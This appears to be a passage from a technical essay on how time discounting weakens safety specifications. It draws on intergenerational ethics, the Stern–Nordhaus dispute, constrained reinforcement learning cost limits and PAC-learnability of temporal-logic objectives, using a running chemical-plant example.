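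Cowen and Parfit illustrate the objection by asking the reader to imagine dying of cancer at 21 because Cleopatra once wanted an extra helping of dessert. Even a small yearly discount, compounded over two thousand years, would have justified her choice.

Mogensen's *The only ethical argument for positive delta* accepts that moral philosophers broadly agree on a rate of zero, but suggests that they may have neglected agent-relative reasons, which depend on how a person is related to those affected. Parents, for example, put their own children first. If people have stronger ties to their contemporaries and their children than to remote descendants, they may have reason to give remote descendants less weight. Mogensen discusses Parfit's objection that such ties provide no reason to discount grave harms. Parents may spend more on their own children than on strangers, but that doesn't make them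 any freer to poison a stranger's well. The objection bears directly on safety specifications.

### The trouble with treating all times equally

Equal treatment has its own difficulties, because an undiscounted total over an endless future is often infinite, and a verifier cannot compare two infinite totals to find which policy is worse. Tjalling Koopmans (1960) and Peter Diamond (1965) showed that the difficulty is not limited to sums. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019) explains their result, any rule that gives a numerical score to endless streams of well-being must treat generations unequally if it meets two conditions. Monotonicity requires the score to rise if some generation gains and none loses. Continuity requires streams that differ only a little to get similar scores.

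One version of the conflict arises from comparing a run with no harm to a run whose only harm is a one-litre spill at step n. By monotonicity the spill makes the run worse, and by equal treatment it makes it equally worse whatever n is. If two runs count as close when they agree for a long time from the start, then the run with the spill gets closer to the clean run as n grows, and continuity requires its score to approach the clean run's score. But it can't, because the first two conditions keep its score lower by a fixed amount.

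Anyone who wants to limit distant harm can reasonably object to this form of continuity, because it already assumes that later differences matter less. But the conflict also arises without that assumption, when the distance between two streams is defined as the largest difference between them at any one time.

The result rules out equal weights but doesn't require geometric ones. The weights 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on also have a finite sum, and they fall much more slowly than geometric weights. With them, the million units of harm at step 5,000 count as 0.04, which is far more than at λ = 0.99 but still well within a limit of 10. Any positive weights with a finite sum must shrink towards zero, so a harm of any fixed size will fall within the limit if it is delayed long enough.

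Chichilnisky and colleagues reply that Koopmans set out to study consumers' impatience about their own future, and they report that Diamond himself argued against using this work to decide whether to discount later generations. Their solution admits only futures in which the expected number of people who ever live is finite, given the chance of extinction, and sets upper and lower limits on each person's well-being. Expected total well-being is then finite without any preference for the present.

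A second difficulty with giving later harms full weight is that it could require one generation to sacrifice almost everything. Arrow, in a passage that Chichilnisky and colleagues quote, imagined an investment open only to the first generation, in which each unit of income they give up yields a small return for ever. Without time preference, they should always give up more, up to but not including their entire income. Similarly, if the plant's tank leaks one drop a day for ever, the undiscounted total is infinite, so replacing the tank would be worth causing any finite spill. Cowen and Parfit answer that if morality seems to require too much of one generation, we should limit the sacrifice it can require rather than give later people less weight.

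### Stern and Nordhaus

These arguments became a policy dispute when Nicholas Stern's review of the economics of climate change called for large and immediate cuts in emissions. Stern set pure time preference at 0.1% a year, to allow for the chance of extinction. William Nordhaus, who developed DICE, had used 3% in 1994. Later versions of the model use lower rates, and Barrage and Nordhaus reduced the rate from 1.5% to 1%.

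| Pure time preference | Weight of a harm after 100 years | After 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% a year (Stern) | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 1% a year (Barrage and Nordhaus) | 0.37 | 0.00005 |
| 1.5% a year (DICE, 2016) | 0.23 | 0.0000003 |
| 3% a year (Nordhaus, 1994) | 0.05 | about 10⁻¹³ |

Economic growth increases the discount on future goods. *Debating Climate Economics* (2019) reports that Stern's overall discount rate was 1.4%, which gives goods a century away about a quarter of the weight of goods today.

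*A Review of the Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change* (Nordhaus 2007) argues that Stern's conclusions depend decisively on a near-zero time discount rate combined with a specific utility function. The Cato Institute's *Nordhaus vs Stern* quotes an example Nordhaus used against that rate, in which scientists discover a "wrinkle" in the climate that will cost 0.01% of world output every year from 2200 onwards. He calculated that, on Stern's assumptions, it would be worth paying about 15% of a year's world consumption today to remove the wrinkle, which he called absurd. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar problem about saving. In a simple model with a 5% return on investment, Stern's values imply that a nation should save 98% of its output however poor it is, compared with 40% for the values Nordhaus used in 1994.

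But the saving result depends on θ as well as ρ. When ρ is zero, the best saving rate in that model is 1/θ, so a θ of 3 lowers it to a third. A high θ protects a poor present from having to sacrifice for a rich future, without giving anyone less weight because of when they live.

The two sides also disagree about what counts as evidence. Barrage and Nordhaus choose ρ and θ to fit market interest rates and returns on capital, and they lowered ρ because interest rates had fallen. Chichilnisky and colleagues object that market rates result from many individual choices, and that people's impatience about their own lives cannot justify discounting other people's. Newell, Pizer and Prest, in *A Discounting Rule for the Social Cost of Carbon*, note that the right values remain in dispute and fit theirs to interest rates and the uncertainty of growth. *The Weitzman premium on the social cost of carbon*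 (2025) uses the stated preferences of almost 80,000 people in 76 countries and calculates a separate cost of carbon from each person's answers. Such a survey can show how impatient people are, but the objection about other people's lives applies to it too.

The dispute hardly matters for the drums, because even at 3% a year, a spill on day 100 keeps 99% of its weight and counts as 992 litres against the limit of 10. Technical work often uses far steeper discounting than economists defend. With one step a day, a discount factor λ of 0.99 leaves a harm with under 3% of its weight after a year. To match a rate of 1% a year, λ would have to be about 0.99997.

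### The present as dictator

Chichilnisky states the complaint against discounting precisely. A rule for ranking endless streams of well-being is a *dictatorship of the present* if, whenever it ranks one stream above another, there is some generation from which no changes to either or both streams can reverse the ranking.

She proves that every discounted sum has this property if well-being is bounded above and below. The proof carries over to costs. Suppose the plant can spill at most 1,000 litres a day, λ is 0.9, and the discounted cost of one policy is a litre lower than that of another. All costs from day N onwards add at most 10,000 × 0.9ᴺ to either total, so changing them can shift the difference between the totals by at most twice that amount. When N is 94 or more, the shift is less than one litre. The first policy therefore still has the lower discounted cost even if it spills 1,000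 litres every day from day 94 on and the second spills nothing. The bound on costs is essential, because harms that grew faster than the discount could reverse the ranking however distant they were.

Chichilnisky also rules out the opposite fault, a dictatorship of the future, in which no finite number of generations can affect the ranking. Her alternative adds a term for the long run to a discounted sum:

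W(α) = λ₁α₁ + λ₂α₂ + λ₃α₃ + … + φ(α)

Here α₁, α₂, ... are the well-being of successive generations, and the weights λ₁, λ₂, ... are positive with a finite sum. The last term, φ(α), is the level at which well-being eventually settles, if it does. Every generation's well-being affects the first part, while φ depends only on the endless future. She proves that every continuous rule satisfying both requirements has this general form, if the rate at which it trades one generation's well-being against another's does not depend on how well off they are. Chichilnisky and colleagues connect a version of the formula to random stopping, where the weight on the long-run term can represent the probability that extinction never comes.

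The extra term makes permanent harm count when it is applied to costs. Suppose we add 100 times the long-run daily cost to the discounted sum and require the total to stay below 10. A leak of one litre a day that never stops adds 100, so it breaks the limit whether it starts on day 100 or day 100,000. If costs never approach a steady level, as with a leak of one litre every 100 days, the result depends on how φ is extended to such streams. Before weighting, the leak contributes 0.01 if φ is the long-run average, but 1 if φ follows the recurring peaks.

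A single disaster, however large, contributes nothing to φ because costs return to zero afterwards. The drums that spill everything on day 100 would still comply, and so would the million units of harm at step 5,000. The criterion protects the forest because extinction lowers well-being in every later period. It would protect the river from one large spill only if the specification counted the damage as a cost on every day it lasts.

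## What does a discounted cost limit guarantee in reinforcement learning?

Researchers who train agents by reinforcement learning usually state the safety requirement separately from the task. Their standard model is the constrained Markov decision process, in which every step brings the agent a reward and may also bring a cost. The policy should earn as much expected reward as possible while its expected cost stays under a limit. In the discounted version, the problem is to maximise

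E[r₀ + λr₁ + λ²r₂ + …]

subject to

E[c₀ + λc₁ + λ²c₂ + …] ≤ θ,

where E is the average over all the runs that chance may produce.

In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei proposed this model as the main formalism for safety during learning. The older alternative is to subtract a penalty for danger from the reward, but the designer has to guess the size of the penalty because there is no way to check before training which size matches a given safety requirement. If the penalty is too small, the agent behaves unsafely, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. With a limit, the designer can specify the requirement directly, though a person still has to choose the threshold. The framework allows cost to be measured by a discounted sum, an undiscounted total over a finite episode or a long-run average. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang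 and colleagues, 2023), a widely used set of simulated tasks, defines cost as a discounted sum over infinitely many steps.

### Two averages

The constraint limits an average over both random outcomes and time. Multiplying the discounted sum by 1−λ makes the weights add up to 1, which turns the sum into a weighted average over time steps. A limit of 10 at λ = 0.99 therefore means that the expected weighted average cost per step must not exceed 0.1, with most of the weight on the first few hundred steps.

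The two averages compound, so under that limit a policy may cause a harm of 1,000 units with a probability of 1% at step 0, 2.7% at step 100, about 10% at step 230, and 100% from step 459 on.

When a limit applies to an average over chance, safe runs can offset dangerous ones. Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021) measured this effect in *Feasible Actor-Critic*, using two tasks from OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) in which a simulated robot collects bonuses among obstacles. The target was for at most 10% of its actions to be dangerous. In one task, a robot trained with a common method that enforces the limit on average took dangerous actions 9.8% of the time, but it exceeded 10% in 47 of 100 test episodes. Their own method, which aims to satisfy the limit from each starting state where that is possible, reduced that number to 8, but the robot earned about a third less reward.

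Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) make a related criticism in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, that an expected total does not distinguish rare severe events from frequent mild ones. With discounting, the total also does not distinguish mild events now from severe ones later.

### From a rate to a limit

The target of 10% is a rate, and a discounted method needs a limit on a discounted sum. Ma and colleagues convert one into the other. A dangerous action costs 1 and a safe one costs 0. If a fraction q of the steps in an N-step episode are dangerous, and they are spread evenly, the average cost of each step is q. The discounted sum is then

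q + qλ + qλ² + … + qλᴺ⁻¹ = q × (1−λᴺ)/(1−λ).

With λ = 0.99 and N = 1,000, λᴺ is about 0.00004, so the conversion from a cost rate to a discounted cost limit omits it. A rate of 0.1 per step then gives a limit of 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10.

*Value constrained model-free continuous control* (2019) had already converted a bound on the cost of each step into a discounted bound by multiplying it by the sum of the discounts. The conversion is exact for the system it considered, which has a stationary distribution. The chance of being in any given state is the same at every step, so the average cost is too. This may not hold for an episode that begins from a particular starting position, and Ma and colleagues state as an assumption that the cost is spread evenly across steps.

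Without the assumption, the limit no longer controls the rate. Suppose a policy behaves perfectly for 230 steps and is then dangerous at every one of the remaining 770. Its discounted cost is

(0.99²³⁰ − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰)/0.01 = 9.91,

which is under the limit of 10. The designer intended to permit 100 dangerous steps. A policy that is dangerous at the first 11 steps and never again has a discounted cost of 10.47 and breaks the limit.

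The table gives the same calculation for three limits, again for 1,000-step episodes at λ = 0.99:

| Discounted limit | Dangerous steps permitted if spread evenly | If they all come first | If they all come last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 25 | 2 | 633 |
| 10 | 100 | 10 | 770 |
| 25 | 250 | 28 | 862 |

Ray and colleagues objected to penalties because a designer cannot tell in advance which behaviour a given penalty will produce. A discounted limit has a similar weakness, since a limit of 10 may allow 10 dangerous steps or 770. Eckel and colleagues propose measuring the expected largest number of consecutive unsafe steps, which would distinguish such policies. This number is 1 for a policy that is dangerous at every tenth step and 770 for the policy whose dangerous steps all come at the end.

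Whether an agent gains by postponing danger depends on how the task discounts reward. Suppose each dangerous step earns one extra point. If reward and cost have the same discount factor, a cost limit of 10 lets the agent earn at most 10 extra discounted points whenever it takes the risks, so it gains nothing by waiting. If the task discounts only cost and counts reward in full, the agent should wait, because the limit allows ten dangerous steps at the start, which earn 10 points, or 770 at the end, which earn 770.

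Using equal discount factors for reward and cost removes this incentive only when the benefit and the harm arrive at the same time. If cheap steel drums save the chemical plant money today but spill solvent on day 100, discounting reduces the weight of the harm but not of the benefit.

In the experiments by Ma and colleagues, both discount factors were 0.99, and the robots trained by their method took dangerous actions about 6% of the time, which gives no sign that they were postponing them. The algorithm also checks the cost limit from states in the middle of earlier episodes, and a policy with 770 dangerous steps ahead of it would fail that check. *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2026) makes this kind of check a formal requirement by bounding the discounted cost that follows every possible history.

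### Discounted in training, counted in full in scoring

The same experiments discounted cost during training but not in evaluation. In training, a dangerous action at step 500 had less than 1% of the weight of one at step 0. Ma and colleagues reported their results as the share of all steps with dangerous actions, which weights every step equally. Ray and colleagues also recommend an undiscounted measure of safety during learning, the average cost per step over all of training.

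*Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026) uses discounted sums but notes that many tasks set the cost limit as an undiscounted total for the episode. It therefore requires the limit to be on the same scale as the cost. If each step costs at most 1, the largest possible total for a 1,000-step episode is 1,000 without discounting and about 100 at λ = 0.99.

A threshold of 25 is common in work on Safety-Gymnasium. If it limits the total cost over 1,000 steps, each with cost 0 or 1, then up to 2.5% of steps may be dangerous. By the conversion above, the equivalent discounted limit is 2.5. A designer who mistakenly entered 25 as the discounted limit would permit a steady rate of 25%.

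Evaluating a trained policy without discounting offers some protection. If the policy were unsafe only in the last 770 steps of a 1,000-step episode, the evaluation would show a rate of 77%, and the danger would be obvious. But the evaluation would miss any harm that occurs after the episode ends. A proof that the policy meets its discounted limit would not include this undiscounted evaluation.

### A limit of exactly zero

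Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, argue that safety-critical tasks should not have a positive cost threshold. They accept one for costs such as wear and tear or battery use, where a little is acceptable. But no collision with a person is acceptable, so a threshold of 25 permits collisions that nobody meant to allow. They also object that a positive threshold mixes the problem statement with a setting that researchers tune to make an algorithm work, which makes training brittle and dependent on the environment.

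Their alternative is to require the expected discounted cost to equal zero. Suppose costs cannot be negative. Every weight λⁿ is positive, so a single positive cost anywhere in a run makes the discounted sum positive. Since the sum is never negative, its average can be zero only if the sum is zero with probability one. A policy therefore complies only if it has no chance of ever incurring a cost, whether λ is 0.5 or 0.999. The drums add 0.027 to the plant's total, so the plant may not use them.

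The argument fails if the specification allows negative costs, such as a credit to the plant for cleaning up old pollution. Removing 0.027 litres of solvent from the river on day 0 would then cancel the discounted cost of the 1,000 litres that spill on day 100.

The guarantee also depends on the total discounted cost being exactly zero. A tolerance of 0.01 permits a spill of 1,000 litres on day 110. This matters for learned policies because training brings the cost towards zero gradually. Wagner and colleagues reduce the cost at each update by at least a fixed fraction of the largest reduction available near the current policy. They prove that an idealised version of this method converges to the lowest achievable cost in problems with finitely many states. The practical algorithm approximates the update with gradients, and its guarantee covers only sufficiently small improvements. If a small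 discounted cost remains after training, it may come from a trivial early harm or a serious late one.

If no policy has zero cost, the theorem guarantees convergence to the lowest *discounted* cost. For the plant's old tank, the policy with that cost may again be to leave the tank in the ground forever.

Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, consider problems where some risk is unavoidable and still use a limit without discounting. They mark certain states as errors, and the run ends when the system enters one. Entering an error state costs 1 and nothing else has a cost, so the undiscounted total for a run is either 0 or 1. Its expected value is the probability that an error ever happens, and the user sets a threshold for it. Geibel and Wysotzki applied the method to a tank that feeds a distillation column, where the liquid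 level and the concentrations have to stay within fixed ranges.

A threshold of 5% then limits the probability of ever making an error to 5%, whether the error comes at step 10 or step 10,000. However, the limit ignores how bad an error is. It is also useless for a plant that runs forever with a constant chance of error at each step, because an error is then certain to happen eventually.

### Discounts that do less damage

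A method may also keep a discount factor but apply it to something other than the amount of harm. Li, Tang and Azizan (2026), in *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability*, start from the probability that an agent never enters an unsafe state. That probability satisfies a recursive equation, but repeated substitution in the equation does not always close in on a single answer. They replace it with the expected value of

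(1−λ) × (g₀ + λg₀g₁ + λ²g₀g₁g₂ + …),

where gₙ is 1 if the agent is safe at step n and 0 if it is not. The products stay at 1 until the first violation and are 0 from then on. Li and colleagues prove that the result is the probability of staying safe until a random stopping time, if the episode has a chance of 1−λ of ending after each step.

If the first violation is certain to come at step n, this value is 1−λⁿ. For the drums at λ = 0.9 it is 0.99997, the same as their score in discounted temporal logic, so a late violation still barely lowers the value. But Li and colleagues prove that for any fixed policy the value approaches the true probability of staying safe forever as λ approaches 1. Their algorithm also recomputes the value at every step and switches to a separate safety policy if it falls too low. With λ = 0.99 and a required value of 0.99, the switch would happen about 458 steps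 before a certain violation, which is early enough only if the agent can still avoid the violation at that point.

A discount on the worst violation can change the verdict itself. Li, Kim and Herbert (2026), in *Safe Score Matching*, give each state a number h, which is positive if the state violates the safety requirement. The undiscounted value of a run is the largest h it will ever reach, so a value of zero or below means that the run is safe. Their discounted version for a given run is

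V = (1−λ)h + λ × max(h, V′),

where V′ is the value at the next step. Suppose h is −1 until step n and then +1. Working backwards from step n gives a starting value of 2λⁿ − 1. At λ = 0.99 this turns negative when n reaches 69, so the discounted value classifies a run as safe although it is certain to violate the requirement 69 steps later. The discounted value does approach the undiscounted one as λ tends to 1.

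Discounting does not cause this problem in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026), which trains a backup policy to bring a robot into a small region where a simple controller can keep it safe forever. A run that reaches this region safely in N steps has the value λᴺ, and a run that enters an unsafe state first, or never arrives, has the value 0. At λ = 0.99, a safe arrival after 1,000 steps is worth only 0.00004, which is still more than 0. Discounting therefore doesn't change the set of states from which success is possible, and only gives earlier arrivals a higher value.

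This works because the discount applies to success. A violation on the way reduces the value to zero no matter when it happens, and once the robot has arrived, no later harm remains to be discounted. Yun and colleagues then restrict the robot's ordinary actions to those that keep the backup manoeuvre available. They tested the method on a simulated four-rotor drone that had to fly a vertical loop under a ceiling. Ten separately trained versions flew 1,000 episodes each without a violation. The drone could recover from 84% of the relevant states with a learned backup policy, compared with 60% with a hand-designed one.

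Their proof that discounting preserves the set of successful states is for systems without randomness. With randomness, a positive value shows only that success has some chance, and the discount can favour a faster but riskier route. For example, at λ = 0.99, a route that arrives in 10 steps with a probability of one half is worth 0.45, while a route that is certain to arrive in 100 steps is worth 0.37.

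### Language models and the end of the episode

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models to reason. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) treats writing an answer as a Markov decision process in which each step produces one token, a word or part of a word. A discount factor would then apply per token, and a long answer can contain thousands of tokens. If the reward for a correct answer comes at the end of 10,000 tokens, a factor of 0.99 reduces its weight at the first token to about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

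*Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025), an openly published recipe for this kind of training, sets the discount factor γ to 1. Models trained this way learned to write longer answers and scored higher on mathematics and science tests. The recipe discounts only reward because it has no cost limit. A cost limit with the same factor would give a harmful final token as much weight as a harmful first one.

With a discount factor of 1, all costs within an episode count equally, but costs after the episode ends don't count at all. Suppose a model writes the maintenance schedule for the chemical plant and earns its reward if the schedule passes a set of checks. If the schedule omits the inspection of the drums, they rust through on day 100, long after the model has produced its last token. No step of the episode includes the cost of the spill, so it gets no weight, whereas a daily discount factor of 0.9 would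 have given it some.

A grader that predicted the spill could penalize the model for it at the last token, at full weight. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* uses simple rules to reward answers to reasoning problems, where what happens afterwards usually matters little. The cut-off matters more for an agent that changes software, contracts or machinery that will still be in use after its episode ends. A harm that occurs just one step after the episode ends adds nothing to the agent's penalty, whereas discounting would take hundreds of steps to make a harm count for little.

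## Why do learning guarantees favour objectives that fade with time?

For discounted sums, there are algorithms that guarantee a good policy after a fixed amount of training. No algorithm can guarantee this for most objectives that cover an endless run and count every harm in full, the kind a designer could use to avoid both a discount and a cut-off at the end of an episode.

The guarantee is PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnability. An objective gives every run a score, and a policy's score is the average over the runs it produces. The user picks a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ, and the learner must return a policy whose score is within ε of the best possible, with probability at least 1−δ. The learner initially knows which states and actions exist but not how likely each outcome is, so it has to try actions in the real system or in a simulator. Each try is one sample.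 The guarantee is demanding because the number of samples must depend only on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, whatever the system's actual probabilities are.

### A horizon for every tolerance

Discounted sums are PAC-learnable because they are uniformly continuous. An objective is uniformly continuous if, for every tolerance, there is some number of steps H such that any two runs that agree for their first H steps have scores that differ by at most that tolerance.

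Discounted sums meet this condition because of the same bound that determines when a verifier can stop calculating. If every step costs between 0 and C, the costs from step H onwards add at most λᴴC/(1−λ), which falls below any given positive tolerance when H is large enough. For the chemical plant, with at most 1,000 litres a day and λ = 0.9, the bound drops below one litre at H = 88.

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023) prove in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* that every uniformly continuous objective is PAC-learnable. Their proof builds a learner that cuts each run off at step H and scores it as if the system then repeated one arbitrary state and action for ever. An existing algorithm for fixed-length tasks solves the shortened problem. At the plant, with H set to 88, this learner could not distinguish drums that rust through on day 100 from drums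 that last for ever if the first 88 days looked the same. It doesn't need to under the discounted score, because the two outcomes differ by only 0.027 litres.

The theorem also covers weights that are not geometric. With the weights 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, all costs after the first H steps add at most C/H to the total, so 1,000 steps are enough to bring the plant's remaining costs below one litre. An objective with these weights is therefore PAC-learnable too, although a longer horizon generally takes more samples. A designer who needs the guarantee can still choose how steeply to discount.

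Uniform continuity is sufficient but not necessary for PAC-learnability. Yang and colleagues show this with an artificial objective that gives a score of 0 to the run whose events follow the pattern abaabaaab…, with ever longer stretches of a, and 1 to every other run. The objective is not uniformly continuous, because another run can copy the pattern for any number of steps before departing from it. But it is trivial to learn. In a system with finitely many states, a policy with limited memory has no chance of producing the whole pattern, so every such policy scores 1. Yang and colleagues know of no similar objective in the literature.

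### What a finite sample cannot settle

A requirement such as "the drums never leak" can be written in linear temporal logic (LTL), which has no discounting. A run scores 1 if it satisfies the formula and 0 if it violates it, and a policy's score is the probability that a run under it satisfies the formula.

An earlier paper, *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021), proves that an LTL objective is PAC-learnable if and only if there is a fixed number of steps, H, after which every run has definitely satisfied or definitely violated the formula. "No leak in the first 100 days" meets this condition, but "no leak ever" does not, because a leak can follow a clean record of any length. Since an LTL formula scores only 1 or 0, uniform continuity with any tolerance below 1 requires runs with the same first H steps to have exactly the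 same score, which is the same condition. Within LTL, uniform continuity is therefore necessary as well as sufficient for PAC-learnability.

The example used earlier to illustrate that discounting is robust also shows why "no leak ever" is hard to learn. Plant A cannot leak, while Plant B has a one-in-a-billion chance each day of leaking 1,000 litres.

| | Plant A | Plant B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that 10,000 sampled days include a leak | 0 | 0.001% |
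| Probability of never leaking | 1 | 0 |
| Expected discounted cost at λ = 0.9 | 0 | 0.00001 litres |

A learner that samples 10,000 days will almost certainly see the same clean record at both plants, so it cannot tell which undiscounted score is right. More samples would help with these two plants, but the learner has to fix the number of samples in advance, and for any number, some leak rate is low enough to go undetected.

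This alone doesn't prove that learning is impossible, because the learner's job is to find a good policy, and neither plant offers a choice. Yang and colleagues add one. In plant terms, imagine a valve with a left and a right setting. At one plant, each day on the left setting carries a chance p that the valve locks safely shut for good, and each day on the right carries the same chance that it bursts. At another plant the settings have opposite effects. Always choosing the safe setting avoids a burst with certainty, and always choosing the other makes a burst certain. For any policy, the chances of avoiding a burst at the two plants add up to 1, so a policy that is nearly perfect at one is nearly useless at the other. If the samples contain no lock and no burst, the learner can only guess. The number of samples N must therefore satisfy

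N ≥ log(2δ)/log(1−p).

Keeping the failure probability to 10% requires about 1,600 samples if p is one in a thousand and 1.6 million if p is one in a million. No fixed number of samples is enough for every p. Yang and colleagues also ran several existing LTL learning algorithms on a problem of this form, with p between 0.1 and 0.001. The number of samples needed to find a near-optimal policy 90% of the time rose steeply as p fell.

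Plant B will run for 2.7 million years, on average, before it leaks, but a hidden harm can be much nearer if the learner takes few samples. If it takes N samples, a harm with a 1/(100N) chance per step has about a 1% chance of appearing among them and arrives after 100N steps on average. For a learner that samples the plant daily for a month, that is about eight years.

### No discounted substitute for "never"

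In general, a designer cannot turn a requirement such as "never leak" into a discounted training reward that has the same best policies. Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) prove this in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, both for safety goals ("never reach a bad state") and for reachability goals ("eventually reach a good one"). In their setting, the designer knows the states and actions but has to choose the reward and the discount factor without knowing the transition probabilities.

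In the proof for reachability, an agent has two routes, one straight to the goal and the other to a waiting room. In the first case, the direct route always works and the agent can never leave the waiting room, so any suitable reward must score the direct route higher by some margin. In the second case, the probabilities are slightly different. The direct route occasionally fails for good, and each step in the waiting room has a tiny chance of leading to the goal. An agent that waits is now certain to reach the goal eventually, so waiting is the better policy. But the discounted score depends almost entirely on an initial stretch of steps, during which almost nothing has changed, so the reward still favours the direct route. Letting the reward depend on the whole history doesn't help, because later rewards still have almost no weight.

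The same reasoning applies to harm. Suppose a plant can install one of two tanks. The risky tank has a 10% chance of bursting at step 1 and is safe for ever if it survives. The rusting tank cannot burst at step 1 but has a 0.1% chance of doing so at each later step, so it is certain to burst eventually. If a burst costs 1 and λ is 0.99, the expected discounted cost is 0.099 for the risky tank and 0.089 for the rusting one. A discounted learner therefore chooses the tank that is certain to burst. A λ of 0.999 would reverse the choice, but if the rusting tank's chance of bursting were one in 100,000 per step, the learner would again choose the rusting tank. The right discount factor therefore depends on burst probabilities that the learner doesn't know.

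Long-run averages are better at preserving optimal policies. Alur and colleagues translate safety and reachability goals into such averages, and *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* (2024) covers LTL in general.

Another option is to weaken the word "always". In geometric LTL, each temporal operator expires with a fixed probability at every step, and a condition under "always" has to hold only until the operator expires. Yang and colleagues prove that objectives in this logic are PAC-learnable. If the chance of expiry is 10% a day, "always" will almost certainly have expired before the drums rust through on day 100, so the drums score almost 1, as they did in discounted temporal logic.

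Alur and colleagues explain the difference by robustness, which de Alfaro and colleagues had counted as a merit of discounting. When the score is discounted, a policy that is optimal for slightly wrong probability estimates is still nearly optimal in the real system. With a safety goal, a policy that is optimal for estimates arbitrarily close to the truth can have no chance of staying safe in the real system, even though another policy is certain to stay safe. They also prove directly that no PAC algorithm exists for safety goals.

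Uniform continuity conflicts with limiting distant harm. If a disaster lowers the score by the same amount however late it comes, two runs can agree for any number of steps and then differ in score by that amount, so the objective is not uniformly continuous. Under a uniformly continuous objective, the learner can stop looking after some step, and a policy can then do harm with almost no loss of score, as it can after the step at which a verifier stops calculating. Discounting makes the learner's missing information about Plant B irrelevant to the score, but it doesn't supply that information or make the plant less dangerous.

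### What the learner would have to know

All these impossibility results assume that the learner starts with no information about the probabilities. But a verifier with a complete world model can calculate the probability that a leak ever happens and compare it with an undiscounted limit, so PAC-learnability is no reason to discount a specification checked against a given model. The problem returns if the model is learned from data, because a leak that has zero probability in the model may have a true probability of one in a billion.

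Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* that, for any LTL requirement, the set of states from which some policy can succeed with certainty depends only on which transitions are possible, not on their exact probabilities. An engineer who can rule out a leak on physical grounds could therefore tell Plant A from Plant B without taking any samples.

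A known lower bound on the probability of every possible event also works. Suppose the learner knows that a leak is either impossible or has a chance of at least one in a thousand each day. After about 4,600 clean days, it can conclude that a leak is impossible, with at most a 1% chance of error. *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger, 2019) gives an algorithm that can use either such a bound or knowledge of which transitions are possible. It often produces reasonably precise results within minutes, whereas earlier methods with PAC guarantees could need longer than the age of the universe for a system with a handful of states. Such a bound is easy to justify for a program whose only randomness comes from simulated dice but much harder to justify for a steel drum, and an unjustified bound would rule out the rare failures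 that the samples miss.

### Knowing how soon events recur

Other methods require a time instead of a probability. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) uses the ε-recurrence time, T. For a given policy, this is the number of steps within which, with probability at least 1−ε, a run enters a group of states it can never leave and visits each of them at least twice. By then its long-run behaviour is visible. T is the largest such time over all policies that choose actions from the current state alone. Given T, the algorithm needs a number of samples polynomial in T, the numbers of states and actions, 1/ε and 1/δ.

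The polynomial can still be large. In one of their tests, an agent on a small grid had to keep returning to two squares while avoiding a trap. With 12 states, four actions and a recurrence time of 19 steps, their formula requires about 71 million samples of each action in each state. The program took about 40 minutes, and every policy they observed was optimal. In another small test, far fewer samples than the formula requires were usually enough.

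If a permanent leak has a one-in-a-billion chance of starting each day, the recurrence time T is about three billion days at ε = 0.05. If a leak is impossible, T is only a couple of days. So the learner needs prior information about the danger to work out how long to look for it. Perez and colleagues show that a lower bound on the transition probabilities also gives an upper bound on T, but this upper bound can be very loose. For ten states and a smallest transition probability of 0.1, it is 740 billion steps at ε = 0.05.

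A related parameter is the expected conditional distance, roughly the average number of steps that successful runs take to reach their target. Svoboda, Bansal and Chatterjee's *Reinforcement Learning from Reachability Specifications* gives PAC guarantees for reachability when the learner knows this parameter. If the average is D, at most a fraction ε of successful runs take longer than D/ε steps, so a learner can ignore later steps and miss few successful runs.

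*PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* (Asadi, Chatterjee and Kebis, 2026) extends the approach to games between two opponents, where one tries to reach the target and the other tries to prevent it. Each player has its own learning algorithm and sees the current state only on its own turn. The number of samples is again polynomial in parameters that include the expected conditional distance. The opponents have to cooperate while they learn, because otherwise a player who could end every practice game with a single bad move would leave the rest of the game unexplored.

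When the target is a harm, knowing such a parameter means knowing that the harm, if it happens at all, usually happens within a certain time. Suppose engineers conclude that drums of this type either fail within 200 days or never fail. A learner can then watch each drum for 200 days and count a spill on day 100 as the full 1,000 litres. The guarantee fails if the engineers are wrong, but they can test their claim on drums, whereas no such test could show that 0.9 is the wrong discount factor.

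A guarantee can also do without a fixed number of samples. *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for LTL Specifications* (2024) studies *regret-free* learning, which measures how far the learner falls short of the best policy over the whole course of learning, without discounting later observations. According to Palasamudram and colleagues, this guarantee still allows the learner to produce non-optimal policies infinitely often.

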